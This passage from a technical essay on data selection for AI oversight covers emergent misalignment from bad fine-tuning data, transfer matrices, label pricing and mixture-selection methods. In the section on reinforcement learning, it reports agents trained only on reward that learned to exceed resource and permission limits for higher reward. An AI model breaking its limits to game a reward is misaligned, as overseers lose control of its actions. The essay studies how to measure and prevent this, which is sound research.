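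The general habit may differ between datasets, though. Li and colleagues, who explain emergent misalignment by closeness to the training data, compared the internal directions associated with misbehaviour in several fine-tuned models. In one Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it misbehave more. A repair that works on a model trained on one kind of bad data may therefore fail on a model trained on another.

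### Good and bad data at equal doses

In the small example, good data spreads exactly as far as bad data. Training the tendency to −1 on code, instead of 1, would push it to −0.8 elsewhere. Good conduct can also spread in practice, as it did when training on ethical advice improved Claude's behaviour as an agent.

Results look much more lopsided in experiments with equal amounts of good and bad data. Betley and colleagues used the same 6,000 coding requests for their secure and insecure datasets, and only the insecure one caused misalignment. Wang and colleagues got the same result with 6,000 right or wrong answers in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that models gave misaligned answers 16.67% to 35% of the time after training on bad data, depending on the model and subject, and rarely gave any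 after training on good data.

These doses are equal, but the starting models already gave almost no misaligned answers, so good data could barely lower that rate. The experiments show that bad data can do a lot of damage to a well-behaved model, but they don't show that bad behavior inherently spreads more easily than good behavior.

Mixing good and bad examples in one dataset allows a fairer comparison of their effects. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. With code, even mild misalignment appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. With health advice, 25% subtly wrong answers was enough. An even split would therefore produce misalignment with health advice but not with code. The comparison is still not entirely fair, because the good examples only had to preserve the model's original behavior.

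A better test would start from a model that misbehaves in about half its answers. Researchers would train one copy on good answers and another on the same number of bad answers to the same questions, keeping the lengths similar. They would then compare how much each copy's behavior changed in other subjects.

### Safety training that carried over

The strongest evidence against a gap between skill and conduct comes from reinforcement learning. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on tasks with an explicit limit, such as a maximum number of requests to an outside service. The agent could always finish the task within the limit, but exceeding it let the agent do more work and earn a higher reward. One version was trained only on the reward for work. Another also lost a fixed amount of reward whenever it broke a rule, and it saw no demonstrations of safe behaviour.

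The penalty worked well on new tasks with new limits and new wordings. Shen counted profitable violations, which earn more than any strategy that follows the rules could. The starting model committed 10 in 288 attempts, the work-only model 135 and the penalized model 1. When given wider permission, the penalized model used it and did almost as much work as the work-only model, so the penalty had not just made it avoid work.

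The table uses a stricter measure, the share of attempts that broke any rule, on tests further from the training tasks. The models in the first three rows had trained on resource limits, while those in the last row had trained only on repairing and certifying software.

| Test | Starting model | Work only | Work with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits for each account | 34% | 81% | 16% |
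| Evidence and approval rules that change midway | 33% | 47% | 11% |
| The same, with permissions that also change | 58% | 55% | 44% |
| Resource limits, after training on software repair | 63% | 74% | 63% |

Safe conduct clearly spread to a new scope of permission and to changing rules. In the last row, however, the penalized model did no better than the starting model on this measure, so it outperformed the work-only model only by avoiding a bad habit. The third row also shows a large gap between skill and conduct. Every model did all the required work, but even the penalized one broke a rule in 44% of attempts.

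These results are compatible with those of Slutzky and colleagues, who studied only imitation and list this as a limitation. An agent that learns from penalties on its own actions may pick up the reason for a rule better than one that copies a teacher. Shen's best results also come from tasks fairly similar to the training tasks. Each of Shen's comparisons uses one trained model per method, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

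Applying the penalty from the start worked much better than adding it later. A model penalized from the start broke a rule in 8% of attempts on the outside-service task. A model trained first on work alone and then with the penalty still broke a rule in 71% of attempts on a similar set of tasks, compared with 92% for a model that continued without the penalty. One possible reason is that the model learns nothing from the penalty when every attempt at a task incurs it. If 92% of attempts break a rule, all eight attempts in a group will do so about half the time.

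Tasks that reward breaking the limit can lead to violations even when they are a minority of the training data. When they made up a quarter of the tasks, the work-only model eventually committed profitable violations in 97.9% of restricted attempts on the outside-service task.

### Scoring skill and conduct separately

An overseer should score skill and conduct separately and calculate a transfer effect for each. Skill could be the share of new tasks that the agent finishes, and conduct the share of finished tasks in which it breaks no rule. In Shen's test with changing evidence and approval rules, the work-only model would score 100% for skill and 53% for conduct. From a combined pass rate of 53%, the overseer could not tell which kind of training to choose.

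Neither the violation rate nor the work score is enough alone. A low violation rate can mean low skill, as it did for the chat-trained models that stopped using their tools. The work score can also rise while conduct gets worse. On restricted outside-service tasks, work-only training raised the average amount of work from 0.675 to 0.908, while the share of attempts that broke a rule rose from 27% to 75%. The overseer needs a record of the agent's actions as well as its results, because an agent can break a rule early and still deliver correct work.

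### Pricing a bad label

The cost of a bad label depends on how far its effect spreads. Let p be the chance that a label is bad and d the chance that a check would catch it. Let h_t be the damage one bad label does on target t, and w_t the money value of that damage. A check that costs c is worth buying when

p · d · Σ w_t·h_t > c,

where the sum covers every target, including the task the label belongs to.

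Suppose that 100 bad labels in a spelling dataset lower the spelling score by 2 points and affect nothing else. In a medical dataset, 100 bad labels lower the medical score by 2 points and also lower the conduct score by 1 point in each of eight other subjects. If every point matters equally, the total damage is 2 points for spelling and 10 for medicine. With the same error rate and the same chance of catching errors, the overseer should be willing to pay five times as much to check a medical label. An overseer who measured only the medical score would miss 8 of the 10 points and pay far too little.

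The damage per label is unlikely to be constant. Wang and colleagues' mixtures suggest that bad examples may do no visible harm until they pass a threshold, which varies by subject, and a lot of harm after that. Training length can also matter. When a quarter of tasks rewarded violations, Shen's work-only model committed profitable violations in 18.8% of restricted outside-service attempts early in training and 97.9% much later. To estimate h_t, the overseer could train trial copies of the model for the full planned length with bad labels at two or three different rates, then test them on subjects outside the dataset.

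Subtle errors deserve particular attention because graders are less likely to notice them, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Measuring a model's internal features may give some warning. The feature linked to morally questionable characters became noticeably more active when only 5% of the code or health examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

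## Picking a training set that covers several targets

For an overseer with several targets, the sources that do best alone do not always make the best set. Two strong sources may help the same targets, while a weaker one helps a target that the others barely affect. A transfer matrix can guide the choice, but the overseer first has to decide how much weight to give each target and what to assume about how sources combine.

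### Three aims

Let G_t(S) be the gain on target t after training on a set of sources S. An overseer who wants the best average gain chooses S to maximize the sum of G_t(S) over the targets, with larger weights on targets that matter more. If the worst case matters most, the overseer instead maximizes the smallest G_t(S).

A matrix of single-source effects does not contain G_t(S) for sets of two or more sources. A third aim, facility location, fills this gap by assuming that the best source in the set serves each target:

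F(S) = Σ_t max Δ(s→t), with the maximum over the sources s in S.

The name comes from the problem of choosing where to open warehouses when each customer will use the one that suits them best. The formula is exact if the overseer trains a separate copy of the model on each source and sends every request to the best copy. If the overseer instead trains a single model on all the sources, the model's gain on a target may be larger than the formula gives, because several sources help, or smaller, because one interferes.

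Choosing training data for the best average score often conflicts with choosing it for the best worst-case score. Suppose a change to the data raises scores by 5 points on 90% of tasks and lowers them by 5 points on the other 10%. The average rises by 4 points, but the tasks that got worse may be the hardest ones. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves a version of this for models that must balance several preferences. When the gain and the loss are the same size, maximizing the average favours the change whenever the group that loses makes up less than half of the total.

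Siboni and Rostami's map contains a conflict of this kind. Before centring, adding multi-hop questions to a mixture raises accuracy on causal explanations by an estimated 13.11 points and lowers accuracy on critiques by 3.45. Adding them would improve the average if the two targets count equally, but an overseer who wants to protect accuracy on critiques would leave them out. Adding definitions raises accuracy on causal explanations by 4.89 points and on critiques by 2.73, so definitions are safer to add first.

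The worst-case aim doesn't help in choosing between sets when no source improves one of the targets, because every set then has a worst gain of about zero. It is better to leave such a target out and label it directly.

### A worked example

Suppose an overseer can label easy questions in English (E), hard questions in English (H) or chats in a low-resource language (L), and wants the model to do well on all three. The table gives hypothetical gains from 1,000 labels of each kind.

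| Source | Gain on E | Gain on H | Gain on L | Total | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 | 6 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| H | 4 | 10 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| L | 7 | 5 | 9 | 21 | 5 |

If the overseer can use only one source, L gives the best average and worst-case gains. The gains below are for an overseer who can collect 1,000 labels from each of two sources and uses the better source for each target.

| Pair | Gain on E | Gain on H | Gain on L | Total | Smallest |
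|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and L | 7 | 10 | 9 | 26 | 7 |
| E and L | 10 | 6 | 9 | 25 | 6 |
| E and H | 10 | 10 | 2 | 22 | 2 |

H is the weakest source alone but belongs to the best pair, because it adds most where L is weakest. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Source Cognitive Taskonomy*, found a similar pattern in models that reconstruct brain scans. They measured transfer between scans from 23 mental tasks and calculated which tasks to train on directly under budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16. Several working-memory tasks repeatedly appeared in the selections, although they were not consistently the strongest single sources. However, they did not train new models on the selected tasks, so these selections may not work better than simpler ones.

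The one-point lead of H and L over E and L is also uncertain, because it depends on four entries in the matrix. Suppose each entry is the average of three runs, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs and independent errors. The lead then has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The overseer should treat the two pairs as tied and choose between them on price or label reliability.

### Ignoring direction and trusting bad labels

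An overseer who assumed transfer was symmetric might average the two directions for each pair of tasks. The effects between E and H, which are 6 and 4, would both become 5. Those between E and L would both become 4.5, and those between H and L would both become 3.

On these averaged figures, E looks best as a single source, with a total of 19.5 against 18 for H and 16.5 for L. E and H look best as a pair, with 24.5 against 24 for each of the other two pairs. But the true total for E and H is 22, so the overseer would lose 4 points by not choosing H and L. Almost all the damage would fall on low-resource chat, which would gain 2 points instead of 9. Choosing sources by their similarity to the targets carries the same risk.

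Unreliable labels can also change which choice is best. If mistakes in the hard labels halve all of H's gains, the total for H and L falls from 26 to 21, while E and L still give 25. The two pairs tie if H's gains fall by only 10%. By the approximation used earlier to compare easy and hard labels, random mistakes in about 3% of yes-or-no labels reduce the labels' value by 10%. The gains would probably fall by less than that, because extra labels usually bring diminishing returns, but in this example it would still be worth having experts check a sample of the hard labels before buying the rest.

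### Prices and fixed budgets

The sources will rarely cost the same. Suppose a label costs $1 for E, $2 for L and $4 for H.

| Sources | Cost of 1,000 labels each | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| E | $1,000 | 18 |
| L | $2,000 | 21 |
| E and L | $3,000 | 25 |
| H and L | $6,000 | 26 |
| E, H and L | $7,000 | 29 |

H and L are now the best choice only if the budget is at least $6,000 but less than $7,000. With a smaller budget, E and L are nearly as good for half the price. With $7,000 or more, adding E to H and L brings 3 more points for $1,000. An overseer with $6,000 could instead buy E and L and spend the other $3,000 on more labels for whichever target matters most.

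These totals assume that buying data from a second source does not reduce the amount bought from the first. If the overseer can afford only 1,000 labels in total, each source in a pair supplies 500, and the total gain depends on how quickly returns diminish. The table gives total gains under two assumptions.

| Effect of halving the labels | L alone | H and L | E and L | E and H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
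| Each source's gains halve, and the two sources' gains add up | 21 | 18 | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| Each source's gains fall to 71%, and only the best source counts | 21 | 18.4 | 17.7 | 15.6 |

L alone has the highest total in both cases. In the first case, a pair's total is the average of its two sources' totals, so no pair can beat the best single source. A pair can still improve the worst case, since E and L together give every target at least 5.5 points, compared with 5 for L alone.

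In the second case, H and L together would outperform L alone only if half the labels gave at least 81% of the gain (21 ÷ 26). An overseer can easily check this by training a copy of the model on half of the labels from one source. If the score falls only slightly, splitting the budget is reasonable.

### Greedy selection

With three sources, an overseer can check every possible set by hand. Ten sources give 1,023 sets, which a computer can still score from a matrix almost instantly. With thousands of individual examples as candidates, checking every set is impossible, and the usual substitute is greedy selection. It starts with the best single candidate and keeps adding whichever one raises the total most. In the example, it selects L and then H, because H adds 5 points and E would add 4.

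Greedy selection comes with a guarantee if adding a source never lowers the total and the total is submodular, meaning that a source adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. Facility location meets both conditions when no entry in the matrix is negative.

To prove the guarantee, suppose the best set of k sources has a total of V and the greedy set has so far reached F. Adding all k of the best sources to the greedy set would bring its total to at least V. Because returns diminish, the separate contributions of those k sources add up to at least V − F, so at least one of them contributes (V − F) ÷ k or more. The next greedy choice contributes at least as much, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap between F and V. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains.

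Greedy selection falls short of the best total by at most 25% for two sources and about 37% for a large number, so it reaches at least 63% of the best total. Vondrák's *Submodular Optimization Tutorial* lists this 63% (1 − 1/e) as the most that any efficient method can guarantee for such problems in general. In practice, greedy selection often does much better.

The guarantee doesn't cover the worst-case aim, because the smaller of two submodular functions is not necessarily submodular, as Krause and Golovin note in a survey. Suppose one source raises the legal score by 10 points and the medical score by 0, a second raises the medical score by 10 and the legal score by 0, and a third raises both by 1. The first two sources each have a worst-case gain of 0, so greedy selection starts with the third. Whichever source it adds next, the worst-case gain is still 1, although the first two sources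 together would have given 10.

Capping the gains avoids this problem. If the overseer is satisfied with 5 points on each target, gains above 5 count as 5. The first source is then worth 5 and the third only 2, so greedy selection picks the first two sources. The usual guarantee applies to the total of the capped gains.

Negative effects cause a more serious problem. Suppose the overseer in the earlier example can also buy a fourth source, X, with gains of 3, 13 and −8 on E, H and L. Under the facility-location formula, L and X together give 7, 13 and 9, a total of 29, so greedy selection prefers X to H. But if one model trains on both sources and the harm subtracts from the gain, low-resource chat improves by only 1 point. The total is then 21, the same as for L alone, and the worst case falls from 5 to 1.

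Greedy selection can fail even if the overseer counts the harm correctly. Suppose one source is worth 12 points alone but cancels the gains from every other source, and ten other sources are worth 10 points each. Greedy selection picks the 12-point source first, and adding others never raises the total, while the other ten together would have given 100. Real sources can come close to this. The critiques, for example, cancelled most of a model's gains on multi-hop questions from the other tasks. After choosing a set, an overseer should therefore try removing each source in turn and see whether any target improves.

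### Existing methods for choosing a mixture

Zamir and colleagues were early to use a directed transfer matrix to decide which labels to buy. Their integer program, an optimization over yes-or-no choices, selects which vision tasks to label and which source or group of sources to use for each target. It can account for each target's importance and the price of its labels. Solving the program takes a fraction of a second, but measuring the roughly 3,000 transfers it relies on took 47,886 GPU-hours. For a set of ten tasks, the method needed about two-thirds fewer labels than training on each task separately, with nearly the same performance.

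Each target in that study had its own small network, so an extra source could not harm the other targets. This makes the facility-location assumption much safer there than in a single language model trained on everything. The program can also handle "target-only" tasks, which the user wants solved but cannot train on from scratch. These resemble tasks that are too hard for an overseer to judge, except that they still had 16,000 labelled images for training the small networks.

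Most later methods set the share of training data that comes from each source. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes several that developers use for pretraining text. RegMix trains many small models on different mixtures and fits a regression to the results. It relies on the ranking of mixtures staying the same for a large model. DoReMi is designed to improve performance on the kind of text the model handles worst. DoGE adjusts the shares to lower the loss on validation data, and UtiliMax treats sources like a financial portfolio, balancing their usefulness, diversity and size.

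Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, designed a method for several targets at once. It measures how much each target improves at a step of training as

(loss before − loss after) ÷ loss before.

At regular intervals, the method gives more weight to the targets that are improving most slowly, then increases the share of training data from sources whose updates would help those targets. In one experiment, this required about 15% more gradient computations.

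A model with 125 million parameters averaged 44.16% on six reasoning tests with GRAPE, 41.02% with RegMix, and 40.89% when it trained on all sources equally. Despite the higher averages, RegMix scored lower than equal shares on one science test (65.9% compared with 67.5%), and GRAPE scored slightly lower on a logic test.

The differences were clearer when the researchers trained on six widely spoken languages and tested on eight others. RegMix slightly helped Catalan, Portuguese, Ukrainian and Polish but made Dutch and Danish worse. CRISP, which chooses sources by their similarity to the targets, helped Turkish and harmed the other seven. GRAPE did better than equal shares on all eight. This is fairly good evidence that an overseer with several targets should not optimize only the average. However, in a larger model GRAPE tended to concentrate on one difficult target late in training, so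 a method that focuses on the worst-performing target can also neglect the others.

Some searches need less computing. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, trained a specialist model on each kind of data and merged the specialists in different proportions instead of training a new model on every mixture. Ranking mixtures by the merged models' scores gave nearly the same order as full training, with a correlation above 0.9. *FastMix* (2026) reports that its search for a maths fine-tuning mixture took 2.2 GPU-hours, compared with 115.9 for RegMix and 117.4 for CLIMB, another method based on many trial models. But these methods need a way to score models on the target, and for an overseer, scoring will often take more resources than the computing.

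### Tests on oversight data

Some researchers have tested methods that select from existing oversight data. In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) started with 259,000 pairs of answers from five safety datasets, with the better answer in each pair labeled. For each pair, they computed the difference between the model's internal representations of the two answers, then used greedy selection to pick 30,000 pairs whose differences were large and varied.

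Their measure of variety is the logarithm of a determinant, which works like a volume. For two pairs of equal strength with a similarity of K, the determinant is proportional to 1 − K². That factor is 1 if the pairs have nothing in common and only 0.19 if their similarity is 0.9, so a near-duplicate adds little. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B. The last column averages a test of truthfulness and a test about toxic language.

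| Training pairs | Attacks resisted | Truthfulness and toxicity tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 52.5% |
| 30,000 at random | 81.1% | 54.1% |
| 30,000 selected | 96.6% | 57.6% |
| All 259,000 | 97.7% | 60.3% |

The selected pairs gave 95% of the full dataset's gain in resisting attacks, but only 66% of its gain on the other tests. Variety seems to have mattered. When the researchers ignored it and chose only the pairs with the largest differences, one kind of attack succeeded 25.5% of the time, up from 10.5%.

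The method solves a different problem from the overseer's, though. It can only choose among pairs that someone has already labelled, so it saves training time but not labelling costs. It also doesn't measure whether training on one dataset helps or harms performance on another, so the varied set it selects could include a dataset that greatly harms performance on others.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) has the same limitation. It combined the best parts of five preference datasets into a mixture 30% smaller than TuluDPO, one of the five, and got better results across 14 tests. The best composition depended on the task, which is another reason to measure each target separately.

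No one seems to have published a test of the whole procedure on human oversight data. Such a test would measure transfer in both directions between several kinds of human labels, use the matrix to choose sources for several targets, train on the chosen sources and compare the result with simpler choices. Siboni and Rostami did most of this for one target at a time, but a language model wrote their examples and a program scored the answers. Until someone runs the full test, an overseer should compare any chosen mixture with an equal split, the best single source and direct labels for the targets.

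### Six checks

Mixtures chosen from a matrix can fail in several ways, some of which do not show up in the average score. These checks are listed in the order an overseer would usually need them.

1. Keep some targets out of every choice, including the choice of aim. If ten sets were equally good and each measurement had a standard error of 1 point, the set that looked best would on average appear about 1.5 points better than it was. *BrainTaskonomy* (2026), which applies the integer program to models of brain activity, makes its selection from validation results alone and then fixes it. The overseer should do the same and use the held-out targets only for the final test. A large gain on the targets used for selection and little or none on the held-out ones means that the choice has fitted noise or features of particular tests.

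2. Spend some labels directly on weak recipients, such as low-resource chat in the worked example. Relying on transfer has failed if a few hundred direct labels raise the score more than thousands of labels from a donor did. The overseer should then move more of the budget to direct labels until their advantage shrinks.

3. Rerun a small probe when the model, corpus or training method changes. Siboni and Rostami's map worked fairly well across model sizes but not on a second corpus, and imitation and reinforcement learning on chat had opposite effects on maths in other experiments. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, found that existing formulas for predicting the best mixture extrapolate poorly to large models. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that methods which fix the shares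 before training need refitting when the datasets change. The overseer can start by remeasuring the few entries that decided the choice and writing down a prediction for the new mixture. The old matrix is no longer useful if a large effect changes sign, or if its predictions are no better than a forecast of no change.

4. Test the order of training, which a matrix leaves out, by training on the same examples shuffled together and in separate blocks. In Siboni and Rostami's order tests with Qwen3-4B, putting the better source last gave 7.75 points more than shuffling for one pair of sources and 3.84 points less for another. Order is a problem if changing it moves a target's score more than changing the random seed does. The overseer then has to choose an order as well as a mixture, and should test both on the final model.

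5. Watch the worst target throughout training. The warning sign is an average that keeps rising while one target stalls or falls, as Dutch and Danish did under RegMix. Before training starts, the overseer should decide how large a loss on any one target would be unacceptable. If a target passes that limit, removing one source at a time from trial runs can show which source is responsible. If no single source is, the target probably needs more direct labels.

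6. Stop trusting the matrix where no labels exist, because no score will reveal that transfer to such a target has failed. The overseer can only look for indirect signs, such as failures on similar tasks that people can judge, predictions that get worse as the targets become less like the sources, or experts who later overturn answers that earlier graders approved. Any of these is a reason to give the model less freedom on that target. Their absence is only weak evidence that transfer has worked, so the overseer should still limit what depends on the model's unchecked answers.
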